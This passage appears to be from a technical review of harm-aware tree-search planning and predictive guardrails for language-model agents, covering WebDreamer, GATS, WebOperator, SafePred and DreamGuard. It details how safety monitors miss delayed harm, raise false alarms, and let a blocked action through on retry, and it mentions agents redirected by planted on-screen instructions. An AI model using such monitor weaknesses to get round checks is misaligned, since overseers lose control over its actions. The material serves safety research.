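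*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), which uses tree search to find better coding agents, applies part of this correction. After the search, it evaluates the two top-ranked agents three more times. But the averages it reports also include the search score, so about a quarter of any selection bias in that score remains.

A planner can also split the samples at each action node in half, using one half to choose an action and the other to estimate the score it passes up the tree for that action. An estimate from half the samples has a typical error 41% larger than one from the full set, so the planner picks the wrong action more often. Splitting the samples also doesn't help with errors in the leaf evaluator, because both halves use the same one.

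Luo and colleagues reduce a related bias by subtracting a penalty for every node in a plan. A large plan can fit accidents in the sampled scenarios, much as a complicated formula can fit noise in data. The penalty makes the planner prefer simpler plans, but it may also make the planner reject a complicated plan that is actually better.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose the true risks of actions like these typically vary by 1 percentage point around 5%. If estimates have a typical error of 2 points, Bayes' rule gives the estimate a weight of 1²/(1² + 2²) = 20% and the prior 80%, so an estimate of 1.9% becomes 4.4%. If all actions have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, their ranking stays the same. But noisier estimates move further towards the prior, so a rarely tried action with a low estimate may fall behind one that the search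 has tested thoroughly. Ben-Haim objects that it isn't clear where the prior should come from. This problem is especially awkward for disasters that have never happened.

An upper confidence limit requires no prior. It replaces the estimate with a value that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. If an action never fails in 149 simulations, the planner can be 95% confident that its risk is below 2%. To be 95% confident about all ten actions at once, it needs 263 failure-free simulations of each, and for 10,000 estimates across a tree it needs 605. Allowing for selection therefore takes relatively few extra simulations, for the same reason that M appears only inside a logarithm in Pariente and Indelman's bound. A strict risk limit takes many more. With ten actions and a limit of 0.1%, each action needs about 5,300 failure-free simulations.

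These counts cover only sampling error and assume that the planner fixes the number of simulations in advance. The planner should use the upper limit only for its final choice, because using it during the search would counteract the exploration bonus.

### When deeper search makes things worse

Deeper search can reduce the effect of errors in the leaf evaluator. Suppose the evaluator scores the shared folder at 5 instead of 10. The average backup multiplies this error by the folder's probability of 0.1, so Script's score is only 0.5 too low. Searching one step further removes the error if the evaluator scores destroyed data correctly. Depth also helps when states become easier to score closer to the end, and when the errors at different leaves are unrelated and cancel out in the average.

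Searching deeper can also make decisions worse, an effect called lookahead pathology. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s in artificial board games, where programs that searched deeper with minimax, the worst-case backup used in chess, chose worse moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that later work linked the effect to three conditions: many moves per position, neighbouring positions with unrelated values, and an evaluator that gives only a few distinct scores.

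Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in MCTS. Every position in their two-player games is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse choices whatever the other settings were. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and strong exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

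Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, UCT can get worse with more search even when every position is scored correctly. If exploration is strong enough, the search visits all branches evenly, so its averages include many positions that follow mistakes. With two moves per position, the share of winning positions one level below the agent's choice is 50 percentage points higher after the right move than after the wrong one. The gap halves with each further level, and after ten levels it is 0.1 points. The proof requires a very large exploration constant, about 330 for a search of 100 nodes, but the effect often appeared in the experiments at much lower values.

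Harm estimates could have the same problem when a single mistake can cause a disaster. Backing up only the harm of the actions the agent would take should reduce this problem.

It is unclear how common the problem is outside artificial games. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, the critical rate was above 0.9, yet deeper search has generally made chess programs stronger. They recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on a planner. Applied to harm, this means checking whether the planner picks dangerous actions more often as simulations increase, which requires test cases with known answers.

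Errors in the world model usually grow with depth too. If the model gives each step a failure risk of 0.5% when the true risk is 1%, it is off by half a percentage point after one step, but over 50 steps it predicts a 22% risk when the true figure is 39.5%. Simulations can also drift into states that couldn't really occur. If 2% of simulated steps do this, about a third of 20-step runs contain at least one such state, and the model's later predictions in those runs build on it. A shorter search reduces these errors but relies more on the leaf evaluator, so the best depth depends on whether the world model or the evaluator is more accurate.

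### Using several models

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks or world models. The planner can average their estimates or, more cautiously, use the highest estimate of harm. Suppose five networks score the ten actions, which each have a true risk of 5%, and each network makes independent errors of about 2 percentage points. If the planner averages the five estimates for each action, the lowest of the ten scores is 3.6% on average, compared with 1.9% for a single network. If it uses the highest of the five estimates for each action, the lowest score is 5.4% on average, slightly above the true risk.

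These gains depend on the networks making different errors. If all five make the same errors, the figure is 1.9% again. Networks trained on the same data probably share many errors. For instance, if the data include no shared folders, all five may score a shared folder as safe. Running five networks also takes about five times the computation, so the search can evaluate only about a fifth as many leaves in the same time.

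Disagreement between the networks at least signals that the planner's estimate is unreliable. The planner should then be more cautious, whereas C-MCTS becomes less so.

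## Building the search tree for a language-model agent

The tree in the clean-up example was given, but a language-model agent has to build its own. Often the same model proposes actions, predicts what each would lead to, and scores the results. States are text, such as a description of a web page or the output of a command. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call the component that makes the predictions a text world model. A designer can prompt an ordinary language model to make the predictions, train one on recorded actions and their results, or have a model write a program that simulates the environment.

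### One planning step of WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe an early agent of this kind, WebDreamer, which carries out tasks on websites. It chooses each action as follows:

1. The model looks at the current page and suggests several actions.
2. It drops the suggestions that look irrelevant.
3. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change.
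4. It scores the imagined result as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (incorrect). The agent repeats the prediction and the scoring several times and averages the scores.
5. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The reactive agent picks an action without looking ahead. The tree-search agent explores by actually clicking, and Gu and colleagues could test it only in a sandbox.

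| Agent | VisualWebArena (sandbox) | Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | Mind2Web-Live (real sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Tree search by real clicks | 26.2 | – | – |

Most of the gain came from the predictions. When the model scored the actions without predicting their results, it did only slightly better than the reactive agent.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model suggested helpful-looking actions that the imagined page didn't offer, so every plan began to look more or less right. This error makes an agent underestimate the risk of harm, because the imagined runs tend to go well.

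The score measures only progress on the task. If Script frees the disk but destroys another team's data, the task is still complete and the score could well be 1. Even if the model scored that outcome 0, Script's average would fall only from 1 to 0.99. Since 0 is the lowest score, destroying data can't be scored lower than a click that makes no progress.

### One planning step of GATS

*GATS* (Williams and Nowicki, 2026) plans mostly without the language model. Its planner looks up each action's effect first in a list of formal specifications, then in a log of past runs. If neither has the answer, it queries a language model and stores the result for reuse. Each answer has a confidence p, which is 1 for a specification and 0.5 for the language model. For the log, p rises by 0.1 with each recorded run until it reaches 1.

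The search picks actions with a version of the UCT rule and keeps a running mean of

value = p · 10 / (d + 1) − λ · (1 − p),

where d is the predicted number of steps from the next state to the goal and λ is a penalty for uncertainty. After a set number of simulations, usually ten, it chooses the action with the highest mean.

Suppose the log contains ten runs of Script, nine of which stayed in the temporary directories, and five runs of Compress. Both plans reach the goal immediately, so d is 0. With λ at 1, Script scores 10 and Compress scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5. GATS prefers Script only because the log contains more runs of it.

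The run that reached the shared folder doesn't affect the score, because GATS predicts only the most frequent result. Its confidence depends on the number of logged runs, not on whether their results agreed, so a plan that went wrong four times in ten would also get full confidence. The log already contains the results a cautious planner needs, and if GATS kept each one with its frequency, Script would have a chance node with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

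GATS solved all 100 synthetic tasks in a test set with dead ends and limited resources. An earlier tree-search agent, LATS, solved 92%, and ReAct, which doesn't search, solved 64%. But GATS had exact specifications for every action, while the other two relied on a language model to work out the effects. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that this favours their method. Because the specifications were exact, the tests also contained no unexpected side effects.

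### What these searches back up

Explicit search is one of several ways to use a world model, and perhaps no longer the main one. Li and colleagues list 16 methods that use text world models while an agent is running. Seven search a tree several steps deep, four look ahead without a full tree search, and five only check or rank actions the agent has already proposed. In their survey, the seven tree searches date from 2023 to 2025 and the five methods that only check or rank actions all date from 2026, though work on search continues with GATS.

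Wei and colleagues report that search helps most in mathematics and programming, where a test can confirm the answer. Without such a test, search usually adds little, and with a poor evaluator it can make results worse. The clean-up falls between these cases because the agent can measure free space exactly but may not find out for weeks that somebody needed the logs.

The usual backup also varies by task. Wei and colleagues list averages or sums for mathematics, the maximum for code, and the minimum for answers that depend on retrieved documents, where one bad step spoils the result. For agents, they list "Max-of-Avg", which averages the results of each action and then takes the highest average. This is the average backup described earlier, applied to reward.

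A language-model agent's search tree often has only one predicted result for each action. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates values for a search that typically looks three steps ahead. The model runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes it give its most likely answer, so it predicts one result per action. The mean, worst case and tail average of a single value are equal, so replacing this planner's backup with any of the cautious ones would not change its decisions.

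WebDreamer backs up progress, GATS backs up closeness to the goal, and Holt and colleagues' planner backs up reward, but none of these planners backs up an estimate of harm. Designers who address harm usually add a separate check. Li and colleagues describe a world model that predicts the result of one proposed action and lets the agent proceed only if the prediction looks good. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) mentions two more checks: a classifier that rates the risk of web actions, and a second model that simulates an action and warns the user.

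Such a filter can stop an obviously dangerous action, but it checks each action separately, so many small risks can pass and still add up to a large one. The same problem arises when a planner resets its risk limit at every step. Filtering after the search can also waste most of the simulations on plans that the filter then rejects. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) removes forbidden actions before they enter the tree and reports that filtering afterwards often failed because early violations had already prevented useful exploration. Its method depends on a language model to turn the user's request into constraints, and some can be missed if the request is vague.

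With some checkers, the agent proposes new actions when every action fails the check. In one that Li and colleagues describe, a judge rates each predicted result, and the agent revises its proposals until one passes. With enough attempts, an action can pass because of an error in the judge's rating, which is the selection problem from the previous section.

### When exploring does the harm

An agent that searches inside a world model can simulate Script a thousand times without affecting any real files. Some agents instead search by taking real actions, and backtrack when a path looks poor. By the time they reject a branch, they may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

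If the agent ran the twenty simulations from the MCTS example on the real server, it would run Compress six times, Prune six times and Script eight times. If each run caused new harm, the mean total would be 6 × 4 + 6 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 50, although the selected plan has a mean harm of only 1. There would also be an 8% chance that one of the Script runs destroyed the data. Backups omit the harm from these runs because they estimate the harm that will follow an action, not the harm done while choosing it. A planner should therefore include exploratory moves in its harm estimate unless it makes them in simulation.

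Real exploration also takes many more actions. In the sandbox tests by Gu and colleagues, the tree-search agent took 10 to 14 steps per task, compared with 4 to 5 for WebDreamer, and ran for about four times as long. To backtrack, it reset the sandbox and repeated its earlier actions up to the point where it would resume.

Many methods assume that actions can be undone, partly because tree search was developed for games, where a program can take back a simulated move without consequence, and because researchers test web agents in sandboxes that they can restore. Resetting a sandbox also removes any damage, so a benchmark that checks only the final result doesn't penalise an agent for what it broke on an abandoned path. *ReAcTree* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that going back is rarely possible outside a simulator, and gives the example of slicing an apple. *Revisable by Design*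 (2026) distinguishes restoring an agent's context from reversing its changes to the world. The context is text, which the agent can always cut back to an earlier point, but it can reverse its changes to the world only in part. If an agent deletes a file and then restores only its context, it will plan as if the file still existed.

### How WebOperator handles destructive actions

WebOperator, from December 2025, searches by taking real actions but tries to identify those it can't undo. Dihan and colleagues call an action destructive if it changes lasting data, such as records on a server, and safe if it changes only the page, as scrolling does. They compare five earlier tree-search web agents and list none as handling destructive actions.

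The agent checks for destructive actions twice. Before acting, it flags most button clicks and any press of the Enter key, but not links or buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". After acting, it looks at the requests that the browser sent. It counts requests that only fetch data as safe, and takes requests that normally create, change or delete data as confirmation that the action was destructive. After a destructive action, the agent discards the rest of the tree and makes the current page the new root, because the earlier pages may have changed.

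WebOperator also tests its path back to an earlier page before using it. It opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page that it can reach by URL, and repeats the few actions needed from there. Before each action, it compares the page with the version from its first visit. If they don't match, it abandons that branch and leaves the main tab unchanged.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Three earlier tree-search agents using the same model completed between 19.2% and 37.2%. About 40% of WebOperator's successes involved backtracking at least once. The next table shows the results on a smaller set of 155 tasks as Dihan and colleagues added each part.

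| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Several suggested actions, no tree search | 54.8% |
| Plus simple tree search | 51.6% |
| Plus destructive-action handling and direct jumps to earlier pages | 51.6% |
| Plus rules that favour safe actions early on | 58.7% |
| Plus testing the way back in a second tab | 60.0% |

Simple tree search made the agent perform worse. Detecting destructive actions didn't help until the agent also used that information to decide what to try next, and that improvement was a difference of two tasks.

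These figures measure completed tasks, not harm avoided. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive, but false alarms mostly just waste time. The paper doesn't report how many destructive actions the first check missed, which matters more because the second check comes after the damage. Both checks would miss a link that changes data through an ordinary fetch request, as some unsubscribe links do. Dihan and colleagues describe the second tab as a backup for missed detections, but it protects only the page in the browser. If the agent repeats an undetected purchase in the second tab, the shop still receives a second order.

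The agent also doesn't distinguish between degrees of harm. It lists up to four untried actions, and when the list overflows, it keeps only the destructive action with the highest reward. All three clean-up plans change lasting data, so it would keep Script and drop the other two.

### Putting undo into the tree

Reversibility is a matter of degree, and some systems now treat it that way. *POLAR* (2026) gives each tool call a reversibility score and describes two other systems that undo a failed job by running compensating actions in reverse order. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes fixed reversibility classes that tools declare in advance. It also cites a warning from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, that an agent shouldn't trust a tool's own label, such as "read-only", unless it trusts the source.

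A planner can also include undoing an action in the tree. Suppose the agent copies the shared folder before running Script. If the script destroys the data, restoring the copy works nine times in ten and reduces the harm from 100 to 5. The mean harm after a disaster is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, so Script's mean harm falls from 1 to 0.145. Its static CVaR at alpha 0.1 falls from 10 to 1.45. The worst case and nested CVaR at alpha 0.1 both stay at 100 because the restore can fail, so a planner that uses either measure assigns no benefit to making the copy.

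### Branches that are missing from the tree

If the model never predicts that Script could reach the shared folder, the disaster isn't in the tree, and the mean, the tail average, the failure probability and the worst case are all zero. The robust planner that reserves some probability for a known failure state is an exception, but it adds the same amount of risk to every action.

Some branches are missing by chance. Even if the model samples outcomes at the right rates, five simulations will include a 1% outcome only about 5% of the time. Being 95% sure of seeing it takes roughly 300 simulations, which is easy for a chess program but expensive when each simulation is a call to a language model.

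Language models often don't sample at the right rates either. A temperature below 1 makes likely words more likely and rare ones rarer. WebOperator proposes actions at a temperature of 0.7, and a designer might use the same setting for predictions. If a single word decided the outcome of each of Script's two steps, this setting would lower a 10% probability at each step to 4.2%, and the probability of destroyed data from 1% to 0.17%. Five simulations would then have less than a 1% chance of including that outcome.

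Other branches are missing because the model lacks the knowledge to generate them, so more sampling won't add them. Li and colleagues cite a study of business software in which language models often failed to predict side effects that spread through systems the agent couldn't see. Training can add to the problem. Gu and colleagues also trained a small world model on 3.1 million web interactions after removing failed ones, so it had little chance to learn to predict failures. Overall accuracy can hide such gaps, since a model that always predicted that data would survive would be right in 99% of Script's runs.

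An agent with a world model doesn't necessarily look for alternatives. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that many agents tended not to consult one even when it would have helped, and that this tendency was stronger in larger or more capable models. Agents that did consult one often simulated only a single future or didn't use the results.

The tree can also be missing safe actions. If the model proposes only three versions of Script, the planner will choose one of them however cautious its backup is. A designer can reduce this risk by adding a few standard options at every action node, such as stopping or asking the user. Harmful outcomes are harder to add this way because they differ from task to task, but the designer can at least require the model to list ways an action could go wrong instead of sampling likely outcomes.

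### One model in all three roles

Using one model for all three jobs is convenient because, as Wei and colleagues note, it removes the need to train and maintain a separate evaluator. But the three jobs are then likely to fail together. If the model hasn't learned that a script can follow a link out of a directory, it won't propose checking for links, predict the accident, or flag a problem when the result is "temporary files removed".

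Suppose each of the three roles overlooks the danger 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would overlook it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If they always made the same errors, the figure would be 20%. Now suppose the errors partly overlap. The model lacks the relevant knowledge in 10% of situations, where all three roles fail, and in the rest each role fails independently 11% of the time. Each role still fails about 20% of the time, but all three fail together about 10% of the time. Treating the roles as independent checks would understate the chance that all three fail by a factor of more than twelve. Multiplying the probabilities of failures that share a cause leads to the same kind of error.

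When the model suggests equivalent actions, WebOperator merges them and adds up their rewards, so two suggestions worth 0.4 each beat a different one worth 0.5. Repeated suggestions therefore count as evidence that an action is good, which could reinforce a mistake the suggestions share. WebOperator varies the information given with each request to get more diverse suggestions, but the same model still writes and scores them all.

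Asking the model to check its own work is a weak remedy. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. It also warns that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them can be wrong in the same way if they share assumptions about what counts as progress. Using a different model as the evaluator may remove some shared errors, but others will probably remain because, as in an ensemble, the models have similar training data.

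Outside evidence can make a large difference. Holt and colleagues tested their planner on a text version of Frozen Lake, where hidden holes end the run. After each run, the planner recorded short facts, such as the position of a hole, and used them in later predictions. It earned an average total reward of 32, compared with 20 for an agent that used the facts without searching. Two search methods without the facts earned −56 and −83, while random moves earned −80. However, the agent found the holes by falling into them, so collecting those facts meant failed runs.

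On the server, the agent can get its evidence more safely by first listing the links in the temporary directories, which changes nothing. If it finds one that leads to the shared folder, it uses Prune, and otherwise it runs Script. Assuming the check is reliable, this plan can't destroy the shared data. It has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9 and a mean harm of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, compared with 10 and 1 for Script alone. The planner can find this plan only if the check is among its options, so a designer shouldn't rely on the model to suggest the check.

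## Getting harm forecasts from a language model

A planner can back up harm estimates only if something scores harm at the leaves. For language-model agents, another model usually does this by predicting an action's result and judging whether it is acceptable. Researchers call such a system a predictive guardrail when it can also block or redirect the action. Most of these systems check one proposed action at a time, but a tree search could use their scores as leaf values.

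### SafePred: from a prediction to a blocked action

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a guardrail from February 2026 for agents that operate a computer. For each proposed action, a language model receives a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. In one response, it:

1. predicts what will change on the screen immediately
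2. predicts the effect on the rest of the task, such as an irreversible change or an obstacle to later steps
3. lists the rules that the action would break
4. suggests a safer way to continue if it found a violation.

A formula turns the list of broken rules into a risk score. If the score is within a threshold, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it receives the explanation, revises its action and its plan, and tries again, up to a set number of attempts. In one of the paper's examples, the agent was about to follow a planted on-screen instruction to stop working. The model found two broken rules, and the risk score was 0.8.

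This score measures how severe a harm would be and ignores how likely it is. Suppose one rule forbids changing other teams' files. If the model's forecast includes the possibility that Script reaches the shared folder, Script gets the same score whether the chance is 10% or 90%. If the forecast omits the folder, Script gets no penalty. The score works like a worst-case backup over the outcomes in the forecast.

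Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They used OS-Harm, which consists of tasks in desktop programs, and WASP, which tests web agents against planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on WASP, checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
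|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These large gains provide little evidence about delayed harm, which SafePred is mainly designed to prevent. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent already followed the rules on 41 of them with no guardrail, so SafePred's perfect score is an improvement of three tasks. With a simple safety prompt, the agent also followed the rules on all 44 but completed only one.

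The paper reports that SafePred completed 35% of the 44 long-term tasks, but this can't be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%. Subtracting the short-term successes from the total successes leaves 11 of 44, or 25%, while the agent alone completed 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

SafePred also nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the running time.

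### DreamGuard: a running estimate of risk

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents a guardrail that takes about 25 milliseconds per check, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the paper's tests. The guardrail uses a language model only to convert text into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network then keeps a summary of the run so far. The summary has a fixed size, so checks don't slow down as the run gets longer.

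Before each action, the network predicts what the summary will be afterwards and derives two scores from that prediction. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately. The other, called prefix risk, estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for prefix risk is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. Lin and colleagues chose these values, so the score isn't a probability of harm.

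DreamGuard combines the immediate score a with two averages of recent prefix-risk scores, b and c. Leaving out the weights, the formula is

combined score = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

If a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and c is 0.4, the result is 0.62. The formula treats the three numbers as independent evidence, although b and c average many of the same scores. This would be a serious error if the result were used as a probability, but it matters less here because DreamGuard only compares the result with a threshold based on the scores of safe runs.

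Lin and colleagues set that threshold by recording the highest score in each safe run and choosing a value that only a small share of the runs exceed. With 99 safe runs and a 5% allowance, the threshold is the 95th-lowest maximum. The allowance covers a whole run, however many steps it has. A run is put on hold if its combined score exceeds this threshold, and an action is blocked outright if its immediate score exceeds a stricter one.

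The next table shows the share of unsafe runs in which each guardrail raised an alarm and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm. SafetyDrift contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps, while the other benchmarks mainly test immediate dangers.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
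| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard did best on SafetyDrift, where Lin and colleagues had trained it and set its thresholds. Elsewhere, with the same thresholds, false alarms were up to eight times as common. The SafetyDrift percentages are also consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If the test was that small, the 3.7% false alarm rate on SafetyDrift reflects a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 19%.

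Predicting the next summary seemed to help DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues scored the current summary instead, its false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, and it caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

They also tested guardrails on a working agent, using 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases. Alone, the agent stayed safe in nine of the unsafe cases and completed 49 of the harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. With TS-Guard, which judges the current action without forecasting, it stayed safe in 32, three fewer than with DreamGuard, and also completed 47.

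### Do the predictions make agents safer?

A guardrail can improve safety even if its predictions are poor, for example by making the agent do less. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) therefore examines three questions separately: whether giving predictions more influence makes agents safer, whether the predictions are reliable, and whether agents act on their content.

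To test how predictions influence agents, the experiment compared agents with no predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass a predictive check. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows with limits on tools and data. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional prediction | Safety, required check | Completion, no prediction | Completion, required check |
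|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The required check improved safety for all four agents, while optional predictions made two of them less safe. Results were worse on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, where the required check raised the share of tasks Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents. The check used about six times as many tokens as the agent alone on HarnessAudit and three times as many on IS-Bench.

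When agents could choose whether to request a prediction, they did so in only 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded correction rate for unsafe actions was at most 20%.

#### Reliability further ahead

Zhao and colleagues tested how reliably seven models forecast risks in recorded runs, up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and up to three on IS-Bench. Many forecasts were accurate overall but missed a large share of the risky actions, which can easily happen when risky actions are rare.

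Several models caught far fewer risks beyond the first action, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, caught a fairly steady share of them when it judged the later action directly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that predictions are still too unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons.

The longer forecasts were hard partly because the model also had to predict what the agent would do. The correct answer for a forecast four actions ahead depended on the fourth action in the recording, which the model wasn't given. A planner chooses the actions in its own tree, so it avoids some of this difficulty. But it needs the probability that harm occurs at any point up to the horizon, and these tests score each action separately.

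#### Altered predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the required check to test whether agents use the content of predictions. They also ran a test that replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, a copy of the environment. The results below are for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
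| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from the sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues take the high safety scores with altered feedback as evidence that the gains needn't come from the prediction's content. This is true of the explanation, but when unrelated text replaced it, the check still had the model's original judgement of whether the action was risky and could block the same kinds of action as before. The result suggests that blocking provided most of the safety and that the explanation mainly helped the agent finish its work. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores, so the explanation may matter more for some agents.

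Reversing the judgement is a stronger test, but its high safety score is misleading. Most actions are harmless, so a reversed check blocks most of what the agent tries to do, leaving it few chances to break rules. Gemini scored 100 for safety in this condition and 4.7 for completion.

The sandbox result is more worrying because it suggests that better predictions may not be enough. The agent had correct information about each action it tested but was no safer than when it relied on the model's predictions. Knowing the effects of one action doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle later ones safely.

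In some runs, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of a plan it had already prepared. In another run, an agent had to pour water near a live power strip. The check blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, but this was impossible. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model gave a risk of 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the check allowed it even though the strip was still on.

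### How far the three papers conflict

The papers' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues based their required check on SafePred's design, and it improved safety on digital tasks with every agent they tried, as SafePred had. The results differ mainly on task completion, which rose in SafePred's tests and usually fell in theirs, possibly because GPT-4o completed only 22% of OS-Harm tasks without SafePred, whose advice could also help it plan. The newer agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests already scored 84 to 90 for completion on HarnessAudit, so they had less room to improve.

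SafePred's reported false-alarm rates also use different units. Chen and colleagues report 4.5% per action on WASP, while Lin and colleagues found 44.4% per run on SafetyDrift. If errors were independent, a 4.5% rate per action would produce an alarm in 37% of safe ten-step runs. The difference in units doesn't explain why SafePred caught only 37% of the unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, so it probably did transfer poorly to that benchmark.

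DreamGuard avoids some of the problems that Zhao and colleagues found, because it stops the action and doesn't depend on the agent understanding a prediction. But most of its results come from recorded runs, where an alarm at any point counts as success. These results don't show whether the agent would have found a safe way to finish.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a forecaster flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and 1% of all actions are harmful. Among 1,000 actions, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Only 9 of the 108 flagged actions, or about 8%, are harmful.

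Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain many failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that 97% to 99% of a detector's alarms were right in a test where 87% of runs failed, and warns that most would be false at realistic failure rates. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the test runs were harmful, and about 60% of the alarms from the best monitor, a language model, were right. If 1% of runs were harmful and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, 15% of its alarms would be right. Under the same assumptions, about 21% of DreamGuard's alarms would be right on SafetyDrift and 3% on AgentDojo.

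False alarms also accumulate along a path. If each harmless step has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, a harmless ten-step path has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of at least one. A planner that discards every path with an alarm would lose about two-thirds of these harmless paths. In practice, false alarms often cluster in the same runs. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) found that when 5% of harmless calls were flagged, 59% of harmless episodes contained at least one flag, compared with 69% if the errors had been independent.

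#### What the backups do with the alarms

To see how false alarms affect a backup, suppose the forecaster checks each final outcome of the clean-up once for destroyed data, and the planner treats every alarm as true.

| Plan | True probability of destroyed data | Average probability reported by the mean backup | Chance that the worst-case backup reports destroyed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 0% | 10% | 10% |
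| Prune | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| Script | 1% | 10.8% | 92% |

The mean backup keeps the plans in the right order on average, but it reports far too much risk. Under a 2% limit, it would reject all three plans on average. If the designer knows the forecaster's error rates, the correction is simple:

corrected probability = (reported probability − 0.1) / 0.8.

This gives 0% for Compress and Prune and 1% for Script. But the difference between 10% and 10.8% is hard to detect. The planner would need about 12,000 independent forecasts for each plan to make that difference twice its standard error. If the forecaster makes the same mistake each time, more forecasts won't help.

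The worst-case backup separates Script from the others much more clearly in this small tree, but a more detailed search makes a safe plan look worse. If the model describes ten harmless variations of what Compress could do, the chance of a false disaster rises from 10% to 65%. A tail average with alpha at 0.1 has a similar problem, because false alarms on 10% of harmless outcomes are enough to fill the tail. With many independent forecasts, every harmless plan would approach the maximum score.

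### Turning scores into probabilities

An alarm is less misleading if the planner treats it as a probability of harm instead of a fact. With the forecaster above, an action that triggers an alarm has an 8.3% chance of being harmful, and one that doesn't has a chance of about 0.1%. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 8.3% of the actions given a risk of 8.3% turn out to be harmful, so a mean backup can use them directly.

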